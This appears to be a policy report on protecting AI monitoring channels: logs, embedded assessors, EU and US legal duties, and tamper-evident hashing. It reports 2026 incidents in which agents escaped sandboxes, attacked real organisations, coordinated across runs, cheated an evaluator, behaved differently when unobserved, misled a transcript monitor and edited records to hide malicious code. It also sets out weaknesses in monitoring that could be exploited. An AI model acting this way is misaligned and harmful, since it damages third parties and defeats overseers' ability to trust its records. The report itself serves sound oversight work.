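# Protecting AI Monitoring Channels from Unauthorised Access and Tampering

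## What an AI monitoring channel is and how it can fail

An AI monitoring channel is the whole path by which information about an AI system reaches a regulator or independent assessor, including the access they use to obtain it. The monitored party is the company that develops or operates the system, and the monitored system is the model or agent whose behaviour the channel records. An agent is a model that carries out tasks by running commands and using software with little human direction. An assessor is an independent body that has access to a developer's models, records or staff so that it can carry out evaluations. One example is METR, a nonprofit that tests the most capable ("frontier") models.

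Banks and nuclear plants have had such channels for decades. In AI they are recent and mostly voluntary, and events in 2026 showed that a company's records can contain evidence of unauthorised access before anyone understands it. Between May and July, agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got past network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) reports that engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. Anthropic then scanned about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and found three incidents, later four, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

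### From event to archive

Take a hypothetical developer whose systems record 10 million events a day and which must make them available to a regulator. An event might be a user's request, a command that an agent runs, or an engineer's change to a safety filter. The time-ordered set of these records is the event log. Each record passes through five stages:

1. Creation. Software inside the developer registers an event and writes down the time, the system, the user and the action.
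2. Storage. The developer keeps the record on machines it controls, perhaps for months before anyone outside asks for it.
3. Transmission. The record travels to the regulator or assessor, over a network or on a physical drive.
4. Opening. An official or assessor opens the record and interprets it, usually with the help of software.
5. Retention. The regulator keeps the record in its own systems, as evidence or for comparison with later records.

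Some channels shorten the path. An assessor who works in the developer's offices opens records where they are, and little or nothing travels.

Ten million events a day is about 116 a second, or 3.65 billion a year. At one kilobyte each, they fill 10 gigabytes a day, which is easy to store and send. But at ten seconds per record, reading one day's log would take about 3,500 people an eight-hour shift, so the regulator has to read a sample or let software choose what to read. A random sample is unlikely to expose someone who alters only a few records. If 100 of the day's records are altered and the regulator draws 10,000, the chance of drawing even one altered record is about 10 per cent. Deleted records cannot be drawn at all.

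### The kinds of channel

The simplest channel is a report that the developer writes. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes incident reporting, which it calls adverse event reporting, as a system that collects information about incidents from developers and users, whether required by law or volunteered, so that regulators and industry can coordinate a response. Developers also write periodic reports, such as the quarterly risk summaries that California's SB 53 requires. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, found that neither SB 53 nor the EU's code of practice specifies what a developer should disclose about the models it uses internally. They suggest disclosing items such as the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews, and sending sensitive details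 to regulators through secure channels.

A report contains only what its writer included, while document requests and logs provided on demand give the reader some choice over what to see. When METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI, they asked how the company had put together its datasets and requested a fuller set of transcripts because the first had gaps. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) use the case to show that people on site can follow up a doubtful answer more easily than people who correspond from outside.

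Model access lets an assessor test the system directly. Most outside testing has used an API, an interface that accepts requests to a model over a network. Some assessors get more access. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text the models produce while reasoning.

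Embedded staff work inside the company. METR ran the first pilot in March 2026, when one employee spent three weeks probing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced work with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo is providing six people for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes OpenAI's list of what assessors may see as needed, which includes model checkpoints (saved versions of a model in training), source code and the monitoring systems themselves. These arrangements depend on the companies' agreement, but California lawmakers now want independent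 safety auditors stationed in the leading companies, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026).

With a continuous data feed, the regulator does not have to request records. The developer's systems send them as events occur, or the regulator's software fetches them. For AI, this remains a proposal. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes a related idea, an automated auditor. This is an AI system that monitors AI development and could detect prohibited activity while preserving the developer's privacy.

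### Continuous supervision

The use of resident staff and constant data is modelled on bank supervision. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, defines supervision as strong information-gathering powers combined with discretion to act on what the supervisor learns. Bank supervisors can read internal documents, interview employees at any level, and require changes when they spot a worrying pattern. For AI, Wills proposes that the law forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. Developers would first submit regular reports. Supervisors could then ask about particular systems, sit in on meetings and, if they found serious risks, delay a release.

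Bank supervisors receive information almost constantly. Large US banks send reports daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly, and in 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 staff assigned exclusively to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Wolters Kluwer (2026), which sells compliance software, forecasts that supervisors will soon pull standard datasets from banks on demand, or receive an alert when a risk measure crosses a threshold. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body overseen by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, already receives automated reports of all transactions in US securities markets and uses software to search them for manipulation.

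The comparison with securities holds only for some AI records. A trade has a price, a quantity and a time, which every firm can report in the same format. Computing use, changes of permission and counts of safety alerts could probably be reported the same way, but a person or another model would have to interpret an agent's three-hour transcript to judge whether it shows deception. For this reason, proposals for continuous supervision usually include people to interpret the data.

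The best-supported argument for continuous assessment is about timing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests on a finished model, shortly before release, could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A developer's internal systems also change constantly, so a copy built for outside testers soon becomes outdated. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend continuous embedded assessment with detailed public reports at least every quarter. A company that knows the questions on a quarterly form can also game it by preparing for them. Continuous supervision is expensive, but only a handful of companies work at the frontier.

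Wills's longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, advocates supervision only where no other form of regulation can do the job and where the goal outweighs the danger of giving officials so much discretion. Officials may also grow too deferential to an industry that pays far better than government. Others doubt that a voluntary arrangement counts as supervision. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited bank supervisors as the precedent for embedding METR, Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objected that METR has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic cannot revoke. This is a sound objection to the analogy, because a monitored party that grants access by agreement can narrow or end it, which a bank cannot do to its supervisor's access.

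Continuity also creates security risks. Every standing connection, resident laptop and copied archive is one more thing to break into, and Wills says one drawback of supervision is that access to company information may make supervisors a target for hackers.

### Four properties of a sound channel

Security engineers usually sort failures under confidentiality, integrity and availability. Oversight needs completeness too.

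Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the information. Monitoring records are worth stealing. Anthropic explains that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. If an assessor tests the hypothetical developer's model remotely and a thief copies the assessor's access key, the thief can see whatever the assessor can, and may raise no alarm because the account is valid. Charnock and colleagues note that stolen credentials are among the most common ways into an organisation, and that leaked keys can stay valid for months.

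A record has integrity if nobody has altered it since its creation. Integrity fails if an engineer at the hypothetical developer changes the times on a dozen records so that a safety alert that took a week to reach a manager seems to have arrived within the hour. An unaltered record can still be false. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that the agents at OpenAI also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and a score that an agent gets by cheating can go through all five stages unaltered.

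Availability means that people with permission can get the information when they need it. METR and Redwood Research had six days on site at OpenAI and could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Short deadlines and missing permissions can cause an availability failure even when nobody acts in bad faith.

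A record is complete when nothing that should be in it is missing. METR's pilot at Anthropic revealed a flaw that could cause the company's live system to misclassify traffic from internal agents, making it much less likely that anyone would monitor that traffic. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Of the four failures, an incomplete record is the hardest to notice from outside, because the regulator sees nothing odd. A gap does less damage when it is disclosed. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but METR had seen that evidence and had the right to tell readers about the redactions.

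### Hashes, signatures and least privilege

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data. The widely used SHA-256 method turns any input, whether one word or a year of logs, into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. A regulator who received a file's hash last month can therefore hash the file again today and compare the two to learn whether the file has changed, though not what changed or who changed it.

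If the hypothetical developer keeps both the log and its hash, anyone who can edit both can change the log and compute a new hash to match. If the developer instead sends the day's hash to the regulator at midnight, the log becomes tamper-evident, meaning that a check can reveal later edits but cannot prevent them. Tamper-resistant equipment makes edits hard to carry out. The nightly hash takes up only 32 bytes, compared with 10 gigabytes of records, but the regulator needs the whole day's file to check a single record against it. The check also won't reveal an edit made to that day's records at 11 p.m., before the developer sends the hash.

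A digital signature shows who approved the data. The signer has a pair of linked keys, one secret and one public. Software combines the secret key with the hash of a document to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that document. A developer that signs its submissions will find it hard to claim later that it sent something else. But the developer can still sign a false report, and anyone who steals the secret key can sign in the developer's name.

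Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access the task needs, for only as long as the task lasts. An assessor on a six-day investigation might get a company-managed laptop and an account that can read agent transcripts but not change them, and that expires on the seventh day. European Central Bank inspectors similarly get read-only access to the relevant systems of the bank they inspect.

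The rule is harder to apply to oversight than to ordinary office work because an assessor often cannot tell in advance which records will matter. If the monitored party alone decides what the assessor needs, it can withhold awkward material and call that security. Critics suspect OpenAI of something similar. They complain, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that no embedded assessor can read the company's internal messages. Charnock and colleagues would give assessors the same access as employees who do similar risk work and have the developer explain any refusal, which would at least give both sides a standard for judging restrictions.

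### Who might attack, and where

An outside intruder may be a criminal or a foreign intelligence service. A company insider acts alone, against the employer's rules. The company itself is the attacker when its managers decide to mislead the regulator. The monitored system can interfere with the records of its own behaviour. An official may be corrupt, or an attacker may have taken over an honest official's account. In the table, "no" means that the attacker has no route except breaking in as an outside intruder would.

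| Attacker | Creation | Storage by the developer | Transmission | Opening by the regulator or assessor | Regulator's archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside intruder | After breaking into the developer | After breaking into the developer | If the connection or its keys are weak | With stolen credentials | After breaking into the regulator |
| Company insider | With access to the recording software | With access to the logs | Before the data leave | In part, by steering what an assessor sees | No |
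| The company itself | Yes | Yes | Before the data leave | In part, through the terms of access | No |
| Monitored system | Yes, through its own behaviour | If its permissions allow, or after a break-in | If it can reach the network | In part, by misleading tests or the AI tools that read records | No |
| Corrupt or compromised official | No | Only if the official's access allows changes | At the receiving end | Yes | Yes |

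The insider and the company can reach almost the same stages, but defending against each requires different measures. The company is the regulator's ally against a lone insider, so its access controls and internal audits help. They do little when the company itself is the threat, because the people who run them answer to the management that wants the record changed. The regulator then needs a safeguard outside the company's control, such as the midnight hash, though even that protects only records that already exist.

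The row for the monitored system would have looked speculative a few years ago. In 2026, OpenAI's agents communicated across test runs that were meant to stay separate. They left each other notes on a message board. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI erased the board and rebuilt the service behind it, but that the agents set up a replacement a few days after testing resumed. An agent with those abilities and a way to reach the log storage would be an insider that can work faster than a person.

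## The channels that AI law creates and the security it demands

The European Union's AI Act gives public authorities a legal right to logs, documents, source code and the models themselves. A developer that invites METR into its offices can later withdraw that access, but it cannot withdraw the authorities' right. The Act has one set of rules for high-risk AI systems, which are products with a sensitive use, such as software that ranks job applicants or identifies people on camera. A second set covers general-purpose models, the large models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that other software builds on. Most duties fall on the provider, which develops the system or model and puts it on the market, and some fall on the deployer, which uses a system in its own work.

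The Act requires event logs for high-risk systems, but its most extensive access rights cover general-purpose models, which leaves a gap in the monitoring of frontier AI. An agent that writes code inside a frontier developer is not ordinarily a high-risk system, so the Act does not require a log of its actions, even if the European Commission can examine the model behind it.

### When the rules apply

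In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards were late and national arrangements for enforcement were behind schedule. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 113*, part of a nonprofit's online edition of the Act, incorporates the changes. The dates that matter for monitoring are now these:

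| Provision | Subject | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 12, 15, 19, 21 and 26 | Logs and cybersecurity of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses listed in Annex III; 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules (Annex I) |
| Article 55 | Incident reports and cybersecurity for the most capable models | 2 August 2025 |
| Articles 70 and 78 | Security and confidentiality duties of authorities | 2 August 2025 |
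| Articles 74, 75a and 92 | Authorities' powers of access and inspection | 2 August 2026 |
| Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 | Procedure for evaluating general-purpose models | 10 August 2026 |

The delay could last indefinitely for some systems. The rules apply to a high-risk system that was on the market before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A single unit on the market is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. Software that changes every few weeks will probably lose this exemption sooner than a machine that rarely changes. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

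National authorities gained the right to demand documents about high-risk systems in August 2026, but providers do not have to write those documents or build in a log until December 2027 at the earliest. Before then, an authority could use its full legal powers and still find that a system has no log.

### The log of a high-risk system

*Article 12*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, track the system's performance after sale, and let the deployer monitor its operation. The provider has a good deal of freedom over what to record for those purposes. Only remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, has a fixed minimum. Its log must contain the start and end of each use, the database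 searched, the input behind any match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. The provider need not record the image behind an unsuccessful search.

Article 12 contains nothing about protecting the log. A hiring system that writes its decisions to an ordinary file, which any administrator can edit, would appear to comply.

Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, fills part of this gap. It requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance, for example by corrupting their training data. It is doubtful that this wording covers an intruder who rewrites the log but leaves the system's behaviour alone, and a manager who orders the rewrite is not an unauthorised third party. The cybersecurity duty therefore protects mainly against outsiders, and a company that falsifies its own log would have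 to be caught some other way.

The Act is more specific about sensitive personal data, such as a person's health or ethnicity. The 2026 amendments let companies process this data to find and correct bias, but the companies must strictly control and document access to it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The Act sets no comparable condition for event logs, although one could have been written in a sentence or two.

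According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, a law firm's copy of the provision, providers must keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. Providers and deployers must keep only the logs under their own control. If a hospital runs a system entirely on its own servers, the provider may have no logs to keep, in which case an authority that approaches the provider first will have to ask the hospital instead.

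Six months is much shorter than the time a regulator has to punish an infringement. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces much of the Act, has five years for the systems it supervises. A provider could therefore lawfully delete a log four and a half years before the Office's power to fine the provider lapses. Privacy is a better reason for a short period than cost, since logs often contain personal data, and Article 19 defers to data protection law where that law sets a different limit. Cost can hardly be the reason, because the hypothetical developer's 10 gigabytes a day come to about 1.8 terabytes in six months and 18 terabytes in five years, which would fit on one large hard drive.

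The AI Office can close the gap case by case, because the 2026 amendments allow it to order a company to retain all data and documents that the Office considers necessary for assessing compliance. The order can preserve only records that still exist when the company receives it, so an investigation that starts in month seven may be too late.

Technical standards could supply some of the missing detail. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, has been under development for this purpose. A provider that follows a standard the EU has formally adopted is presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. If the final standard includes protection against alteration, many providers would have a practical reason to build it in, even though Article 12 does not require it.

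### Requests and inspections

Article 21, which the Future of Life Institute also reproduces, requires a provider to give a competent authority access to a system's logs when it makes a reasoned request, again only if the provider controls them. The Institute's *Article 74* adds full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data sets. Where appropriate, the authority can get this access through an API or another remote connection, "subject to security safeguards" that the Act does not specify.

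The weakness of a channel that works by request is that the provider learns what the authority is interested in while the provider still has sole custody of the log. The provider then has until the deadline to hand over the file. Unless the authority already holds something like the nightly hash, it has only the provider's word that the log is the original.

The authority can get access to source code only if it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and only after it has exhausted tests and audits based on the provider's data and documents, or found them insufficient. This applies the principle of least privilege and limits the number of copies of valuable code. However, the authority has to begin with material that the provider wrote. If the documents are false but consistent, the authority may never see a reason to ask for the code that would contradict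 them.

The 2026 amendments made the AI Office the sole supervisor of many systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with exceptions including critical infrastructure and law enforcement. The office also supervises AI systems within the largest online platforms and search engines. Its officials may enter a company's premises in the EU, examine and copy records on any medium, ask staff for explanations, and seal premises or records for as long as the inspection requires.

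The Act's closest equivalent to tamper evidence is a seal, which works well on a filing cabinet but not on a log spread over hundreds of servers. To get the same effect with a log, an official would have to copy it or take its hash at the start of the inspection. The amendments provide for copies but have no rule on hashes. The right of entry also stops at the EU's borders, and the largest American developers have much of their infrastructure outside the EU. For these developers, the AI Office would have to rely on remote inspection and on its power to order access to a system and explanations of how it works.

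The Act backs these powers with financial penalties. A company that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to the AI Office's request risks a fine. A company that refuses an inspection can face a penalty for each day of refusal, up to 5 per cent of its average daily income or turnover. The threat of fines is the Act's main protection for the integrity and completeness of the information, and it deters only companies that think they might be caught.

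### The Commission's access to general-purpose models

The strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. According to *Article 55*, from the law firm activeMind.legal, providers of these models must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay and ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Monitoring records benefit from this security if they are stored on the same infrastructure, but the article does not specifically protect them.

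Providers can rely on a code of practice to show that they comply until a formal standard exists. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to define which attackers their security should withstand, including insiders. They also agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or a proper search finds nobody suitable. Much of the security chapter concerns theft of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, and a company could protect those well while still letting many engineers edit its safety logs.

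The European Commission's *Article 92* contains the power to go and look. The AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model if the information it has already requested is not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The detail is in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The access that the Commission may demand includes:

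- use of the model through an API;
- internal access, including every level of access that the provider gives its employees;
- source code and model weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while interacting with the model.

This is far more than most assessors have had under voluntary arrangements. The regulation also deals with providers who obstruct an evaluation less obviously, by granting access that is too slow to use. At one request a minute, a test of 50,000 questions would take nearly five weeks. The Commission may set minimum requirements for speed and capacity, and the provider must ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation.

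#### Switching off the provider's logs

Companies ordinarily log what outsiders do on their systems. The regulation lets the Commission require a provider to disable any logging that could track or record the Commission's access, to the extent necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation.

A provider that can read the test questions can train the model on them before the next round. It can also learn to recognise the evaluators' traffic and route it to a more cautious version of the model. In either case, the Commission would be measuring how well the provider had prepared for the test.

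But the same logs help to catch intruders. Suppose a thief steals an evaluator's credentials while logging is off. The account may have access to the weights and permission to change the system's state. The provider's security staff would normally notice a very large download at three in the morning, but without logs they would have no record of it. The provider would also have no record of what the evaluators did if it later disputed the findings. The regulation does not require the Commission to keep its own log to replace the one it switches off, or explain how officials would confirm that logging had stopped on machines the provider runs.

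The words "to the extent necessary" allow a sensible compromise. Officials could leave logging on for connection times, accounts and data volumes, which would expose a theft, and switch it off for the questions and answers. Alternatively, an independent body could hold a fuller log and open it only in a dispute. The regulation allows both arrangements but requires neither, and a provider with a legal duty to keep its model secure has good reason to press for one of them.

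#### Outside experts

The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation, from a standing list, from the scientific panel or through public procurement. When it assesses their independence, it must consider shared ownership, governance, management, staff and resources, as well as any contract with the provider concerned or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. A strict ban would exclude many of the people who know frontier systems best. For example, METR and Apollo Research both agreed in autumn 2026 to work inside developers, and the Commission would probably have to consider those agreements if it wanted to appoint either body in the following year.

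Experts must undertake to keep sensitive information confidential, intact and available to the Commission, and to maintain appropriate security protocols throughout the appointment. Before appointing them, the Commission must assess whether they have such protocols or access to them. It may dismiss an expert who fails to protect confidential information adequately. The regulation names no security standard, requires no test of the expert's own systems and sets no deadline for reporting a breach. A three-person research group and a large audit firm could both meet these requirements while providing very different levels of protection. This is a concern because the material may include the weights of a frontier model.

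#### Signed documents and live feeds

Documents to and from the Commission must normally be sent digitally and carry at least one qualified electronic signature. This is a digital signature backed by a certificate from a supervised provider, and EU law gives it the same effect as a handwritten one. The Commission treats a document as not received if it cannot verify the signature, or if the file contains malware or is unusable. The sender then has a chance to correct the problem. Registered post and hand delivery are allowed only when digital delivery is impossible or exceedingly difficult.

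The signature protects a document only from the moment of signing. If a manager deletes awkward entries from a log before a colleague signs the file, the Commission still receives a valid document. The regulation relies on duties of honesty to deal with this kind of falsehood. A provider's written reply to preliminary findings must be correct, complete and not misleading. The Commission may reopen a case that it closed based on false or incomplete information.

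The regulation also introduces continuous data feeds into EU AI law. Where a provider shares information in real time or near real time, through an API or an equivalent, the Commission defines the method and duration and may first invite the provider to propose alternatives. This rule governs how a feed is run but does not oblige every provider to set one up. The signature requirement covers documents, so it is unclear whether each item in a feed needs a signature. The regulation also leaves encryption to any technical specifications the Commission chooses to issue.

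### What authorities must do with what they receive

National authorities have had security duties since August 2025, more than two years before the first high-risk system must keep a log. The European Commission's *Article 70* requires them to take appropriate measures to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity. They must also have enough permanent staff with expertise in AI, cybersecurity and data protection, among other fields. Member states review these needs every year and report to the Commission on the authorities' money and staff every two years.

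The Future of Life Institute's *Article 78* has the more specific rules, which also bind the Commission. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary for assessing the risk and exercising their powers. They must protect it with adequate and effective cybersecurity measures and delete it as soon as they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for.

Deleting a log protects it from theft, but can also leave an authority unable to detect a false record. Suppose a developer hands over its March log in April and a slightly different March log in October. An authority that has deleted the first version and kept no record of it cannot tell that the log has changed. Keeping the first log's 32-byte hash would solve most of this problem at very little risk, because nobody can reconstruct a large log from its hash. The Act has no rule on whether an authority may keep the hash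 after deleting the file, and the Commission could usefully settle this in guidance.

Authorities also share the information they receive. When the AI Office receives a serious incident report about a high-risk system, it must promptly pass the relevant information to the authority in the provider's member state. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain machine-readable documents from market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police products on sale. The Commission and member states may exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have signed confidentiality arrangements. These transfers all have a purpose, but each new holder is another place from which the information could be stolen.

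A company facing a fine also has a right to see the evidence, some of which may come from other companies. Under Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, the Commission gives unredacted documents only to named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, who may not show them to the company they represent. The Commission sets the technical means and duration of access and can require them to read some or all of the documents on its premises. An expert who takes a job with the company or a competitor within three years of the investigation's end must tell the Commission and assure it that the access has ended.

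The Act protects technical documentation most tightly when police, immigration or asylum authorities are themselves the providers of certain high-risk systems. The documentation stays on their premises, and market surveillance authorities can see it immediately or obtain a copy, but only through staff with the appropriate security clearance. Article 78 gives private developers no equivalent protection, although some of their documents would be at least as valuable to a foreign intelligence service.

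### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers must also send the office their summaries of catastrophic risk from models in internal use. The office must limit access to reports about internal use to staff with a specific need to know, and must protect those reports from unauthorised access. The law also requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased model weights, but it doesn't require the same for the test results and logs they use to write the summaries.

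New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to report safety incidents to the state. It creates an oversight office within the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers.

### Where the duties stop

Neither the EU provisions nor SB 53 requires tamper-evident event logs. Their closest requirement is the qualified signature on documents. In the table, "explicit" means the text specifically protects monitoring information at that stage, "general" means a broader duty probably covers it, and "none" means the text has no such duty.

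| Text | Creation | Storage by the developer | Transmission | Opening by the regulator or assessor | Regulator's archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 12 (logging) | None; requires a log but no protection for it | None | None | None | None |
| Articles 19 and 26 (retention) | None | None; sets a six-month minimum | None | None | None |
| Articles 15 and 55 (cybersecurity) | General, against outsiders | General, if records sit on the protected system or infrastructure | None | None | None |
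| Articles 21 and 74 (access on request) | None | None | General; unspecified safeguards for remote access | General, through Article 78 | General, through Article 78 |
| Article 75a (AI Office powers) | None | Explicit, once officials order retention or seal records | General; fines for false or incomplete answers | None | None |
| Articles 70 and 78 (authorities' duties) | None | None | None | Explicit, without technical detail | Explicit, without technical detail |
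| Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 | None | None | Explicit for documents; left to the Commission for live feeds | Explicit for evaluations and outside experts | Explicit for experts' holdings and access to case files |
| California's SB 53 | None | None; covers model weights | General; a confidential route for risk summaries | Explicit for reports on internal use | Explicit for reports on internal use |

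## False and missing records from the monitored party

How easily a regulator can catch a company that supplies false information depends on how the record came to be misleading, which can happen in three ways:

1. Behaving differently when observed. An agent at the hypothetical developer asks for approval before every risky command during a week of tests, then stops asking when the tests end.
2. Failing to record an event. The developer adds 200 servers and nobody installs the recording software on them.
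3. Changing a record afterwards. A manager deletes the entry for a safety alert three weeks after the alert.

Only a change made after the log was written can leave a trace in it, because the log previously had different contents. The deleted entry may survive in a backup, leave a gap in the numbering, or make the file's hash differ from the one the regulator received at midnight. The log of the test week is accurate, so it will pass checks for any of these signs. The log that omits the 200 servers never contained their events, so there is no earlier version to compare it with. The regulator needs information from outside the log to discover either problem.

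A monitored party can produce false or incomplete records without acting in bad faith. The flaw in traffic classification that METR found at Anthropic, for example, was an accident. A regulator who finds a gap usually cannot tell at first whether it was deliberate, and the same checks find both deliberate and accidental gaps.

### The Volkswagen emissions case

The standard precedent for behaving differently when observed comes from the car industry. From 2008, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with engine software that could recognise an official emissions test, in which the car runs on rollers in a laboratory and follows a fixed pattern of speeds. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation of September 2015, the software detected a test from signals such as steering position, speed and air pressure, and then ran the pollution controls fully.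 On the road it weakened them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

More laboratory tests of the same kind would not have revealed the problem, because the laboratory's readings were correct. A study with a different purpose revealed it. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research nonprofit, expected American diesels to be cleaner than European ones and commissioned West Virginia University to measure some on the road. The researchers fitted three cars with portable instruments connected to the exhaust pipes. They drove one, a Volkswagen Passat, nearly 4,000 kilometres from Los Angeles to Seattle and back.

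Their results, published in May 2014, showed a Volkswagen Jetta emitting 15 to 35 times the legal limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, was mostly at or below the limit, which made instrument error an unlikely explanation.

Volkswagen took another 16 months to explain the results. It first attributed them to technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and in December 2014 it recalled cars for a software update. California's regulator tested updated cars and found that they still exceeded the limit. Volkswagen admitted what the software did only when American regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models. The agency's notice covered about 482,000 American cars, and Volkswagen said that about 11 million worldwide had the software. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in US criminal and civil penalties. One of the charges was obstruction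 of justice, because employees had destroyed documents.

The EU has required road tests for new types of car since September 2017. The equivalent for AI would be to compare a model's behaviour in tests with records of its ordinary work, collected by someone other than the developer. This is harder to arrange than a road test because outsiders cannot borrow a model that a developer uses only internally, whereas the university could obtain a Jetta and drive it on a public road. The European Commission's power to have a provider's logging switched off helps to hide a test from the company, but the model may still detect it.

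Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software deliberately, so investigators could look for evidence in code and correspondence. But a model can learn during training to behave differently under test without anyone intending it, so there may be no email or line of code that reveals the behaviour.

### AI systems as a source of misleading records

An AI agent writes much of the record of its own behaviour, including progress notes and the reasoning text it produces between actions. The cybersecurity-test incidents of 2026 are the best evidence so far of how reliable that material is.

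Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three incidents in July, and a longer Anthropic assessment added a fourth in September. All four happened in exercises where a model had to retrieve a secret from a target machine. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target and deleted records there.

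Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence or evade oversight in these incidents. Each involved a single model pursuing the task it had been given. But the reasoning text was an unreliable record of what had happened. Mythos 5 wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. In July, Anthropic largely accepted such statements and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. In September, it withdrew that judgement and said it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

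The company changed its mind for several reasons. Separate copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise a real system when shown the same computer output without the surrounding history. When the company reran the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Mythos 5 was also more likely to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers, a small example of behaving differently when observed.

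Anthropic found that the same reasoning text would also have misled a monitor that reads transcripts afterwards. In a test, the monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because it classified the environment as simulated on the basis of the model's reasoning, even though nobody had altered the transcript. A regulator should therefore give more weight to the commands and network connections in a log than to the model's explanations of them.

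#### The UK incident

AI agents used deception in a July incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one cybersecurity challenge, for which the institute had deliberately allowed internet access. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

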